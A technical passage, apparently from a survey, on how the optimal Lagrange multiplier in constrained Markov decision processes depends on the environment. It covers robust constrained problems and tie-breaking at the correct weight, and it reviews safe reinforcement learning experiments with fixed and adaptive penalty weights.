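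The bounds that Tercan and Ozay derived for a new starting distribution do not directly apply to new dynamics, because the old values V may violate the new dual inequalities. The old multiplier still gives an upper bound on the new optimal value, but computing this bound requires solving the penalised problem again under the new P. In the two-state example, the multiplier from q = 0.5 gives a bound of 1.32 at q = 1, where the true value is 1.25.

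### Kinks and jumps

The derivative applies until the active pairs change. λ* then jumps or merely has a kink, depending on why they change.

Suppose that only walking becomes more dangerous. Its expected cost is w, running still costs 3, and the budget is 1.5.

| Expected cost of walking w | Options in the optimal mix | λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | Walk and run | 2/(3 − w), rising from 1 to 1.33 |
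| 1.5 to 2 | Rest and walk | 4/w, falling from 2.67 to 2 |
| Above 2 | Rest and run | 2 |

At w = 1.5 the probability of running reaches zero, because walking alone uses the whole budget. Resting replaces running in the mix, and λ* jumps from 1.33 to 2.67. The policy changes gradually, since the agent almost never runs just before this point and almost never rests just after it.

At w = 2, walking and resting still have positive probabilities, but running has become an equally good use of the cost budget. The dual inequality for running holds with equality, so the old and new sets of active pairs give the same V and λ*. The multiplier is therefore continuous at w = 2, with a kink, and the policy jumps instead. Just below w = 2 the agent walks about three quarters of the time, and just above it the agent runs half the time and rests the other half.

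In general, λ* can jump when the occupancy measure of an active state-action pair falls to zero. If an unused action becomes worth taking while the occupancy measures of all active pairs are positive, λ* has at most a kink. If an unused action becomes worth taking at the same point where an active pair's occupancy measure falls to zero, λ* and the policy can both jump.

Under the Slater condition, λ* can jump only at dynamics where the optimal multipliers fill an interval, such as k = 2/3 and k = 2 in the accident example. The dual function g(λ) varies continuously with P, and the Slater condition keeps its minimisers within a bounded range. As P approaches a limit, any limit of the optimal multipliers therefore minimises the limiting dual function. If that function has only one minimiser, λ* must converge to it.

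### Continuity of the optimal value

The optimal value behaves better than the multiplier, provided the Slater condition holds. Suppose that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 and that each next-state distribution changes by at most ε in total variation distance. Every discounted step then moves at most ε of probability between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so a fixed policy's total reward and cost each change by at most

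δ = γε/(1 − γ)².

Let π₀ be a policy with slack ξ ≥ δ under the old dynamics. Averaging the old optimal policy's occupancy measure with that of π₀, with weight δ/ξ on π₀, gives a policy whose old cost is at most d − δ. Its new cost is at most d. Its new reward is at least

v(d) − δ(1 + (v(d) − J_r(π₀))/ξ),

where the fraction is the Slater bound on λ*. Exchanging the old and new dynamics gives a similar limit on how much the optimal value can rise. Small changes in P therefore cause small changes in v, although the limit can be loose. At γ = 0.99, a change of ε = 0.001 already gives δ = 9.9, about a tenth of the largest possible total.

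Without slack, the optimal value itself can jump. In the two-state example, suppose every episode begins on the left, with γ = 0.6 and a budget of 0. An attempt to move has a net cost of 1 − 1.5q, which is positive for q below 2/3, so even a single attempt would exceed the budget and the optimal value is 0. At q = 2/3 the net cost reaches 0 and the optimal value jumps to 2.5. A budget of 0.01 removes this jump, but λ* rises to 250 at q ≈ 0.661 before it drops to 0.

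*Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) treats continuity more generally. It replaces the transition probabilities, costs and discount factor with sequences that converge to given limits, and studies the corresponding sequence of linear programmes. Altman and Shwartz had a partly practical purpose, and used the sensitivity results to analyse how well an adaptive controller performs when it estimates P while operating.

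Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, established conditions under which the optimal value and policy are stable when costs, transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Their analysis allows a general multichain structure for discounted costs, but for long-run averages it assumes a single ergodic chain, in which the system keeps revisiting one group of states. They also studied singular problems, in which the optimal value and policy jump.

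Long-run averages need the stronger assumption because even a tiny transition probability can determine where the system ends up. Suppose a machine costs 0 per step while it works and 1 per step after it permanently breaks down. Its average cost is 0 if it never breaks down, but 1 if it breaks down with probability 0.0001 per step. With γ = 0.99, the same change raises the discounted total only from 0 to 0.98, out of a possible 99.

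The discount factor can cause a similar singularity. When all totals are scaled by 1 − γ, adding up the flow equations shows that the occupancy measure sums to one. At γ = 1 both sides of that sum are zero, so the equations no longer imply this. Altman conjectured in 2006 that the relation between the discounted and average-cost programmes reflects a general property of singularly perturbed linear programmes. Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues confirmed this in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016).

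### Uncertain dynamics

A designer who does not know P exactly may want one policy that works for a whole set of possible dynamics. A robust CMDP maximises the lowest reward over that set, subject to a limit on the highest cost:

maximise min over P of J_r(π,P), subject to max over P of J_c(π,P) ≤ d.

In some cases this is no harder than an ordinary CMDP. In the two-state example, lowering q never increases a policy's reward and never reduces its cost. So if q can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the agent only has to solve the problem for q = 0.5, and the multiplier is 1.55.

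Uncertain costs are also fairly easy to handle. If each c(s,a) lies in a known interval, the worst case sets every cost to its upper bound, because occupancy measures cannot be negative, and the problem remains a linear programme. Uncertain transitions are harder because P determines which occupancy measures are possible. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) models them as deviations from observed probabilities that can depend on one another within a state but not across states. The resulting problem is non-convex because it has bilinear constraints, which contain products of unknowns.

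Robust problems without a cost constraint are easier under a similar assumption, called rectangularity. In its simplest version, the worst-case next-state distribution for one state-action pair does not restrict the choice for any other. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains how rectangularity lets an agent find optimal policies by adapting the classical fixed-point algorithms. At each step, the agent evaluates an action by the worst next-state distribution in that action's set. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that the exact version of this problem is in NP when the uncertainty is separate for each state-action pair, because the worst-case value of a proposed deterministic policy can be checked in polynomial time.

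A cost constraint removes this advantage because the dynamics that minimise reward may differ from those that maximise cost. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, point out that the Lagrangian then combines returns from different environments, so it is no longer the return of a single decision process with reward r − λc. Training a robust agent on r − λc solves a different problem, since it evaluates reward and cost under the same worst-case dynamics. A policy's worst-case return on r − λc is therefore at least as high as its Lagrangian, and can be higher.

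The duality gap may also be positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and γ = 0.5. The agent starts at home, where it earns a reward of 1 per step. It can stay or try to leave for an outpost, from which it always returns one step later. At the outpost it earns none of the first reward but one unit of a second, and it must guarantee a certain total of the second reward. An attempt to leave fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for the first reward is a low failure probability, and the worst case for the second is a high one.

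Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a required total of 1, but that requirement is infeasible because no policy can guarantee more than about 0.22. Their formulas do give a feasible example when the requirement is 0.1. The best stationary policy then tries to leave with probability 0.42 at each step and guarantees a reward of 1.727, while the minimum of the dual function is 1.755. Because of this small gap, no fixed weight makes the best stationary policy optimal for the Lagrangian. At a weight of about 2.45, always staying ties with always trying to leave, and both have a higher Lagrangian value than the best stationary policy. In an ordinary CMDP, all three would tie.

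The gap in this example depends on the restriction to stationary policies. If the agent instead randomizes once at the start, choosing always to try to leave with probability 0.45 and always to stay otherwise, it guarantees 0.1 of the second reward and 1.755 of the ordinary one. More generally, the worst-case reward of such a mixture is at least the weighted average of the individual policies' worst-case rewards, which restores concavity. Ma and colleagues note that others have proved strong duality for a different class of policies.

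Memory can also help when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example in which the agent must collect at least one unit of utility on average. The agent first passes through one of two states, each with nominal probability 0.5. One gives a unit of reward and the other a unit of utility. Both lead to a last state, where the agent chooses one more unit of reward or of utility. An agent with memory chooses whichever it has not yet received, so it always ends with one unit of each. If the probabilities can shift by 0.1 either way, an agent without memory must choose utility with probability 0.6, in case the utility state has probability only 0.4. Its reward is lowest in a different case, when the reward state has probability 0.4, so it can guarantee a reward of only 0.8. Without uncertainty, both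 agents get an expected reward of 1, consistent with the theorem that an ordinary CMDP does not require memory.

Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining utility requirement to the state and solve a small constrained problem at each step. The agent must then meet the remaining requirement from each state it reaches, where possible. An average constraint is less strict because a surplus on one path can make up for a shortfall on another.

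Even with a suitable weight, the penalised problem may be hard to solve. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues constructed a case with only two possible dynamics in which gradient methods get stuck at a policy that is not optimal, because the gradient of the objective under one cancels the gradient of the constraint under the other. The same paper proposed an algorithm meant to avoid this problem, but a later erratum withdrew its guarantee. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) showed that gradient methods can also get stuck without a cost constraint when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. According to the erratum, that paper also proves that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard even when the uncertainty is separate for each state-action pair.

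Ma and colleagues avoid multipliers. Their algorithm improves the worst-case constraint value when the policy violates the constraint, and otherwise improves the worst-case reward. They prove that it reaches the optimum up to an error that grows in proportion to the size of the uncertainty set. They tested it on a four-by-six grid with a short path past obstacles and a longer, safer one. Moves were deterministic in training but could slip in the test. The robust algorithm learned the longer path, while a version that ignored the uncertainty learned the short one, which can violate the constraint when moves slip.

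## Whether a correct or a very large penalty is enough

Even though λ* changes with the environment, a designer may want to train on a penalised reward because any standard algorithm can do so. The designer could recompute λ* for each environment or make the penalty so large that its exact size should not matter. Each approach works at some budgets and fails at others.

### Ties at the correct weight

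Every optimal policy of a CMDP is also optimal for the penalised problem at λ*, but the penalised problem can have other optimal policies that do not solve the CMDP. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why. The penalised problem is an ordinary decision process, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every optimal policy of the CMDP has to randomise, then some deterministic policy is also optimal at λ* but does not solve the CMDP. The same argument applies to any other reward function on the same states and actions, since none can have a randomised policy as its only optimum.

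When the actions are rest, walk and run (with rewards 0, 4 and 6 and costs 0, 1 and 3), a budget of 2 gives λ* = 1. Walking and running then both have a penalised reward of 3. An algorithm that returns a deterministic policy will return either one that walks, which leaves 1 unit of the budget unused, or one that runs, which exceeds the budget by 1. The constrained optimum does each half the time, but every other mixture of walking and running has the same penalised reward.

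With one constraint, all the policies that tie at λ* satisfy

J_r(π) = v(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d),

so they lie on a single straight segment of the graph of v. The ends of the segment are deterministic policies. The error from choosing the wrong one is the distance from d to that end, which may be negligible in a large problem with many short segments. The problem disappears if d is at a kink and the weight lies strictly inside the interval of optimal multipliers. Elsewhere, a designer can stay within the budget by setting the weight slightly above λ*, which selects the cheaper end of the segment at some loss of reward.

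Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice wins the same amount on average whatever she does, but only uniform play protects her if Bob changes his strategy. In the CMDP, the agent corresponds to Alice and the multiplier to Bob. At a budget of 2, walking gives a Lagrangian of 4 + λ and running gives 6 − λ. Both equal 5 at λ = 1, but any other λ lowers one of them, while the even mixture gives 5 at every λ.

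The ties can extend to every policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base, R₀. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. The agent's goal is to maximize its time at the base while spending at least a third of its time in each region in the long run. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability in every state is optimal, and divides the agent's time equally among the three places.

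In the penalised version, the agent earns 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. Its behaviour depends on the weights as follows.

| Weights | Optimal behaviour | Requirements met? |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Spend half the time at the base | Not both |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ forever | Only for R₁ |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ forever | Only for R₂ |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Depends on the policy chosen |

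With the optimal multipliers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every step earns the same reward. Every policy is therefore optimal for that reward, and the agent can't use the multipliers to choose between policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that finding the right policy among the tied ones can be as hard as solving the original problem.

In this example the agent could use memory instead of randomness, for instance by repeating the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current place cannot do this, because it always sends the agent from the base to the same region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method gives the agent a form of memory by adding the multipliers to its state.

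### Mixing policies

With one constraint, the designer can repair a tie by mixing the two deterministic policies at the ends of the segment. If π_a has a cost below d and π_b a cost above d, the agent should draw π_b at the start of an episode with probability

(d − J_c(π_a)) / (J_c(π_b) − J_c(π_a)).

This formula requires both policies' costs in the current environment, which λ* does not provide. A new starting distribution can change the correct mixture without changing λ*, as in the example with starts A and B. A designer who recomputed only λ* might keep the old mixture even though it now exceeds the budget.

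Learning algorithms often update the policy and the multiplier in turn, and their guarantees apply to a mixture, which is a random draw from all the policies produced along the way. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this requires storing every policy, and that the policy drawn may violate the constraint badly even if the mixture satisfies it on average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add that averaging the policies' parameters, such as network weights, is not the same as averaging the policies.

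In the monitoring task, suppose the agent draws one of four deterministic policies and keeps it forever. It alternates between the base and R₁ with probability 1/3, alternates between the base and R₂ with probability 1/3, stays in R₁ with probability 1/6, and stays in R₂ with probability 1/6. The expected share of time is 1/3 for each place, as required, but the agent leaves one region unmonitored in every run. A designer who needs each run to be acceptable must have the agent randomise during the run or give it memory.

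### Entropy regularisation

Another remedy is to change the objective so that ties disappear. Entropy regularisation adds τH(π) to the Lagrangian, where τ > 0 is a chosen coefficient and

H(π) = −E[Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t)]

is the policy's discounted entropy, which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. Gladin, Lavrik-Karmazin and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, prove that the regularised problem has exactly one optimal policy for each λ. Their algorithm can therefore find a good multiplier first and then obtain the final policy by solving the penalised problem once more, without a mixture.

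The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's regularised penalised value. On the one-step menu, Q is r − λc. The table gives the results for a budget of 2.

| τ | λ* | Reward at λ* | Cost at weight 0.9 | Cost at weight 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no regularisation) | 1 | 5, if mixed correctly | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.76 | 1.24 |
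| 1 | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.06 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.40 | 1.60 | 1.54 |

Regularisation turns the step function C(λ) into a smooth curve, so a small error in the weight λ causes only a small error in cost if τ is large enough. The multiplier then also determines the mixture. At τ = 0.1, λ* is 1.00 for a budget of 2 and 1.05 for a budget of 1.5, while without regularisation it is 1 for both.

However, the new multiplier is for a different problem, which maximises reward plus τ times entropy. It depends on τ and on everything that determined the old multiplier. At τ = 1, cutting the budget from 2 to 0.5 raises the multiplier from 0.95 to 4.01, about as much as without regularisation. A weight tuned in one environment can therefore still be far from the right value in another.

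Entropy regularisation also reduces the agent's reward. With |A| actions, the discounted entropy lies between 0 and log|A|/(1 − γ), so the regularised optimum earns at least v(d) − τ log|A|/(1 − γ). Gladin and colleagues have a term of this form in their error bound, and they choose a smaller τ when they want higher accuracy. A small τ keeps the loss small but makes the steps in C(λ) steep again.

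Finally, the regularised policy takes every action with positive probability, including those the designer wants to rule out. On the menu, it sometimes walks or runs at every finite weight, so it can't meet a budget of 0. Gladin and colleagues exclude such budgets by assuming the Slater condition.

### When a very large penalty works

A budget equal to the lowest attainable cost, d_min, is the case that suits a large penalty. This happens, for example, if the cost counts visits to a forbidden area and some policy never goes there. The graph of v begins at d_min, and its first segment is the steepest. Let λ̄ be the slope of that segment, or 0 if v is flat from the start:

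λ̄ = the larger of 0 and the maximum of (J_r(π) − v(d_min)) / (J_c(π) − d_min) over deterministic policies with J_c(π) > d_min.

With any weight above λ̄, the agent chooses a policy with the highest reward among those with the lowest cost, which is the constrained optimum. The agent does not have to randomise, and the designer does not need to know λ̄ precisely.

The designer needs to know roughly how large λ̄ is, because it depends on the environment. In the two-state example, if the budget is always the lowest attainable cost and staying left attains it, λ̄ equals (1 − γ + γq)/(1 − γ − γq), the formula from the previous section, where q is the probability that a move succeeds.

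| Discount factor γ | λ̄ if moves succeed half the time | λ̄ if moves always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.55 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.49 | 2.85 | 50 |

At γ = 0.49, a penalty of 10 is more than three times the size needed when half the moves succeed, but only a fifth of the size needed when all of them do. When all moves succeed, λ̄ grows without limit as γ approaches 1/2 from below. When γ is above 1/2, moving lowers the total cost, so λ̄ drops to 0.

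Rare accidents can require very large penalties. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra unit of reward and causes an accident of cost 1 with probability p, and the budget is 0. The agent avoids the shortcut only if the penalty exceeds 1/p. A penalty of 1,000 is enough for p = 0.01 but not for p = 0.0001. If the penalty stays at 1,000 while the shortcut is made safer in this way, the agent starts taking it, and the expected cost rises from 0 to 0.0001. The violation is small, but it may matter if the designer meant the prohibition to be absolute.

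The starting distribution matters differently than at looser budgets, because to reach the lowest average cost, the agent has to reach the lowest cost from every starting state that can occur. So λ̄ is the largest of these states' individual thresholds, however small their probabilities are. In the example with starts A and B, the threshold at a budget of 0 is 1 if every episode begins in B, and 4 if any begin in A. In the second case, a penalty of 2 would fail, although the expected cost would be at most the probability of starting in A.

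Setting λ further above λ̄ also helps if training is imperfect. If the agent's penalised return is within δ of the maximum, its cost exceeds d_min by at most δ/(λ − λ̄), and its reward falls short of v(d_min) by at most δ. But a higher penalty may increase δ, because λ multiplies any error in the agent's estimate of future cost. A penalty far above the threshold could therefore make the agent neglect differences in reward.

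### Looser budgets and penalties on the excess

If the budget is above d_min, a very large penalty still drives the cost down to d_min, so the agent satisfies the constraint but loses v(d) − v(d_min) in reward. On the menu, every penalty above 4 makes the agent rest, which loses 2 units of reward at a budget of 0.5, 5 at a budget of 2, and all 6 at a budget of 3. A change in the environment can also leave the budget above d_min. For example, a designer may set a robot's budget at the lowest collision rate possible on a wet floor, where some collisions are unavoidable. On a dry floor the lowest possible rate is smaller, so the same large penalty may make the robot more cautious than the budget requires.

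A large penalty can work at any budget if it applies only to the excess over the budget. Consider the objective

J_r(π) − w max(J_c(π) − d, 0).

A policy within the budget incurs no penalty and has a return of at most v(d). A policy over the budget has a return of at most v(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d), so if w > λ*, its return minus the penalty is below v(d). Every w above λ* therefore gives the constrained optimum, and a single large enough w can work for many environments.

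An ordinary decision process can't express this objective with a fixed reward for each state and action, because the penalty depends on the policy's average cost over all episodes. Applying the penalty to each episode separately would change the constraint. At a budget of 2 on the menu, an agent penalized 3 per unit of excess in each episode would never run, since running would be worth 6 − 3 = 3 and walking 4. Its average cost would be 1 instead of 2.

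A smoother version squares the excess and weights it by β/2. At a budget of 2, with β at least 1, the best policy on the menu then exceeds the budget by 1/β, which shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero. At that optimum, the penalty rises at a rate of β × 1/β = 1 per unit of cost, which is again λ*. The augmented Lagrangian method combines such a quadratic term with a multiplier that it updates during training. Lu and colleagues show that each policy step then resembles training on a penalised reward whose weight depends on the policy's current cost. They warn that too large a β makes the optimisation ill-conditioned, so it responds very unevenly to changes in different directions. Ramirez and colleagues criticise fixed penalties but exempt penalties on violations.

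### Restricted policy classes

The guarantee that λ* exists, and that the constrained optimum is one of the optimal policies for the problem penalised with λ*, relies on the agent being able to use any policy. The attainable pairs of cost and reward then form a convex set. If the agent can use only some policies, the set may not be convex.

Suppose the agent must choose one option from the menu without randomising, and the menu also has a slow jog with reward 4.2 and cost 2. At a budget of 2, the jog is the best choice. In the penalised problem, it beats walking only if the weight is below 0.2, and running only if the weight is above 1.8. No weight satisfies both conditions, so no penalty makes the agent choose the jog. An agent that can randomise does better by mixing walking and running evenly, which has the same expected cost and an expected reward of 5.

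There can be good reasons to insist on a deterministic policy. Szepesvári mentions websites and autonomous driving, where random choices make a system harder to explain and hold accountable. But he shows that even checking whether a deterministic policy can satisfy the constraints is NP-hard. The proof turns a directed graph with N vertices into a decision process whose actions follow the edges, with a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves a chosen vertex. A deterministic policy that returns to this vertex every m steps earns a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ^m). Two constraints can force this total to equal 1/(1 − γ^N), which is possible only if the policy visits every vertex once before returning. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

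The cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues shows the same failure with a continuous choice. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at most ε, and the solution is x = arcsin ε. The slope of the penalised objective is zero there when the penalty weight is ε/√(1 − ε²), so this weight is a Lagrange multiplier in the local sense of calculus. But the penalised objective is concave, so at this weight the solution is its maximum, not its minimum. For ε = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.58 and minimising the penalised objective gives the end point π/2. For ε = 0.8, the multiplier is 1.33 and minimising gives the other end point, 0.

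The best objective value without randomisation is √(1 − ε²), while the dual problem gives 1 − ε. At ε = 0.5 these are 0.87 and 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.37. Choosing at random between the two end points would close this gap. Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed penalty can reach only those points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope. A designer would already have to know the curve around the constraint level to tell whether the desired point is one of them.

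Neural networks also restrict the policies an agent can use, though a flexible network may restrict them very little. Paternain and colleagues call a parametrised class ε-universal if it contains a close approximation to every policy, with action probabilities that differ by at most ε in total in any state. Suppose that rewards and costs are at most B in absolute value. Replacing a policy with its approximation then changes its total reward and total cost by at most

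Δ = Bε/(1 − γ)².

The best unrestricted policy for the tighter budget d − Δ gives a bound on the duality gap, assuming that some policy costs strictly less than d − Δ. Its approximation in the restricted class costs at most d and earns at least v(d − Δ) − Δ. If λ′ is an optimal multiplier at the tighter budget, this is at least v(d) − (1 + λ′)Δ. The dual value for the restricted class lies between this lower bound and v(d), so the gap is at most (1 + λ′)Δ. A good parametrisation therefore has a small gap, unless γ is close to 1 or the constraint is so tight that λ′ is very large.

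Paternain and colleagues state their bound with 1 − γ in the denominator, where it should be (1 − γ)². Their version is correct for totals multiplied by 1 − γ, but their problem uses unscaled totals. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, and −1 per step forever after. If every policy in the class takes the wrong action with probability at least 0.01 at each step, then ε = 0.02. At γ = 0.9, the best such policy earns 8.35 instead of 10, a loss of 1.65. With a constraint that never binds, the printed bound on this loss is 0.2, and the corrected bound is 2.

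They also tested coarser policies in the grid world with two bridges, by making the agent treat groups of neighbouring cells as one. The duality gap grew with group size, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

The bound may not apply to common policy networks. Paternain and colleagues point out that many networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. The cosine example requires randomizing between two distant actions without ever taking the ones in between, which such a network cannot do. A designer can restore convexity by training several networks and drawing one at random at the start of each episode, but mixtures have drawbacks, including single episodes that far exceed the budget.

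## What fixed penalties did in experiments with trained agents

A designer who cannot solve a CMDP exactly has to find a penalty weight by trial, usually by training agents at several weights and keeping one at which the agent's cost is close to the limit. Such experiments show how a trained agent's reward and cost change with the weight, and how much the selected weight differs between tasks. They are less useful for explaining why it differs, because the tasks usually differ in several ways at once and training rarely finds the best policy for a given weight.

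### A sweep across navigation tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a large sweep on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark that builds on Safety Gym. Depending on the task, a simple robot that turns and drives on a flat surface must move in a circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box while keeping its cost within a limit of 25.

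For each task they chose 25 weights, including 0. At each weight they trained ten agents with different random seeds for ten million steps, for 1,000 runs in total. They averaged reward and cost over the last 5% of training and looked for the weight at which the cost curve crossed the limit. They also trained agents with an automatic update, which raises the weight when cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below.

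| Task | Fixed weights tried | Reward with the automatic update, compared with the selected fixed weight | Best reward within the limit (automatic) | Time over the limit (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 0 to 2 | About the same | 47.0 | 44.7% |
| Goal1 | 0 to 7.5 | About the same | 18.8 | 47.3% |
| Button1 | 0 to 8 | Higher | 5.2 | 24.4% |
| Push1 | 0 to 3 | Higher | 3.0 | 20.8% |

The last two columns come from separate, longer runs. The time over the limit includes only steps after the agent first reached the limit.

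The selected weight was smallest for Circle1, larger for Goal1 and largest for Button1. It was smaller for Push1 than for Button1, although Spoor and colleagues consider Push1 the most complex of the four tasks. They conclude that task complexity does not predict the right weight.

The size of the rewards does not explain the order either. Circle1 had by far the highest total reward but the smallest selected weight, even though a task with larger rewards would need a larger weight if the tasks were otherwise identical. In theory, the multiplier depends on how much extra reward one more unit of cost brings at the limit, which can be small even when the total reward is high.

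Spoor and colleagues also trained agents with the automatic update at limits of 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200 in each task. Lower limits generally led to lower rewards, and the relationship between reward and cost was almost linear in all four tasks. If the frontier were exactly straight, λ* would be the same at every limit between its two ends. An agent that solved the penalised problem exactly would jump from one end of the line to the other as the weight passed λ*, and no fixed weight would reliably give a cost of 25.

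The measured cost curves did cross 25, perhaps because the frontier bends slightly, so that a narrow range of weights covers many different costs. Training may also respond only partly to a change in weight. Averaging could also produce a crossing. If five of the ten agents at some weight had a cost of 45 and the other five a cost of 5, the mean would be 25, although no agent was near the limit. Entropy regularisation also smooths the curve, but it is not the explanation because the experiments set its coefficient to zero.

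All four tasks involve navigation with similar ways of avoiding collisions, so they cover a narrow range. Spoor and colleagues suggest extending the study to other problems, such as locomotion. They also did not adjust for differences in reward scale between the tasks, and they leave open whether doing so would make the results more alike.

### Why an automatic update can beat the best fixed weight

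On Button1 and Push1, the automatic update earned more reward than the selected fixed weight at about the same cost. A policy that is optimal at any fixed weight earns the most reward possible for its cost, so the agents trained with the fixed weight had not maximised the penalised objective.

This argument depends on training and evaluation measuring reward and cost in the same way. The experiments used OmniSafe, which by default applies the limit to the undiscounted cost of an episode but discounts future cost in the policy update, here with γ = 0.99. Training on Push1 had also not fully converged. The gap may therefore be partly due to the difference in discounting or the length of training.

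Spoor and colleagues attribute the higher reward under the automatic update to the course of training. The weight started at 0.001, so the agent first learned to earn reward and later to reduce its cost. With the fixed weight, the agent faced the full penalty from the start and improved more slowly and cautiously.

A fixed weight at which a trained agent meets the budget is therefore not necessarily λ*. As the first section showed, an agent whose penalised return is δ below the maximum can end up on either side of the budget when its weight is close to λ*. If a trained agent meets the budget at different weights in two tasks, λ* may differ between the tasks, the agent may have learned one task better than the other, or both.

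With the automatic update, agents exceeded the limit between a fifth and almost half of the time during training after first reaching it. Because such methods approach the limit only gradually, Spoor and colleagues suggest judging them by the best policy that training produces, which a designer could then deploy.

### The Ant-Circle test

An earlier experiment shows how abruptly behaviour can change with the weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to run in a wide circle. The safe region was narrower than the circle, so the robot could not follow the whole circle without incurring cost. They compared fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 with their own algorithm, which handles the constraint directly.

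With a penalty of 1, the robot maximised reward and accumulated very large costs, while with a penalty of 5 it minimised cost and never learned to earn reward. A fivefold increase in the penalty was enough to produce this change. Similarly, an agent choosing between rest, walk and run goes from running to resting as the penalty rises from 0.9 to 4.1.

The robot may have earned no reward at a penalty of 5 because earning nothing was optimal at that weight. Or some policy may have earned more than five times its cost and the robot failed to find it, perhaps because its early attempts to run mostly led to penalties. The learning curves for the fixed penalties do not show which explanation is correct. A designer would need a weight above 1 in either case, but only the first explanation implies that λ* is below 5.

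Achiam and colleagues penalized the robot for time spent outside the safe region, and also added to each step's cost the estimated probability that it would enter an unsafe state within a fixed time. The estimate came from a learned model that they updated throughout training. The robot could therefore be penalized while still in the safe region, and the penalty for the same movement could change as the model improved. The weights of 1 and 5 apply to this modified cost, not the original one.

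In the same task, Achiam and colleagues also trained agents while adjusting the multiplier. The robot roughly satisfied the constraint until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply. Until then, a small multiplier was enough because the robot could gain little reward by leaving the safe region. Once it could run, it gained more reward per unit of cost, and the multiplier took time to rise enough to offset this.

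The weight an agent needs can therefore change during training even though the environment stays the same. A partly trained agent can in effect produce only a restricted class of policies, which has its own trade-off between reward and cost. If a designer chooses a fixed weight from short training runs, an agent trained for longer with that weight could violate the constraint.

Starting with a very high multiplier is not a reliable remedy. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 in two simpler tasks where the robot was a point mass. The agents satisfied the constraint but sometimes earned substantially less reward.

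### Weights applied after training

A weight can also change an agent's behaviour after training. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on records of how another agent explored and solved many tasks, in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. On a new task, the network adapts by using the history of its own actions, rewards and costs as input, while its parameters stay fixed.

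The network assigns a probability π(a) to each action and also predicts the action's immediate cost ĉ(a). Kwon and colleagues then choose actions with probabilities proportional to

π(a) exp(−λĉ(a)).

The predicted cost is divided by the standard deviation of the immediate cost in that environment's training data. At λ = 1, raising an action's predicted cost by one standard deviation makes the action about 2.7 times less likely relative to the others. This λ applies only to the cost of the next step and is not a training penalty, so it does not estimate λ*, but it does show whether a single weight has similar effects in different environments.

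The experiments used five environments. In DarkRoom, the agent searches a grid for a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. PointGoal and CarGoal are navigation tasks in which the robot cannot sense goals or hazards until it reaches them. HalfCheetah and Ant are running tasks with a hidden speed limit.

For each environment, they tested weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. They set an upper limit at the largest weight for which the agent kept more than 75% of its λ = 0 reward, both at that weight and at every smaller one tested. Among the weights up to this limit that did not clearly reduce reward, they chose the one with the fewest violations as the fixed weight for comparison. In CarGoal, no weight met the reward condition, so they used the one that came closest. The table gives both weights and the fixed weight's results on new tasks, averaged over three training seeds.

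| Environment | Upper limit on λ | Fixed λ | Episodes over budget, λ = 0 | Episodes over budget, fixed λ | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, fixed λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 0.877 | 0.831 |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 | 13.9% | 13.7% | 0.156 | 0.150 |
| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 | 20.1% | 18.7% | 0.506 | 0.484 |
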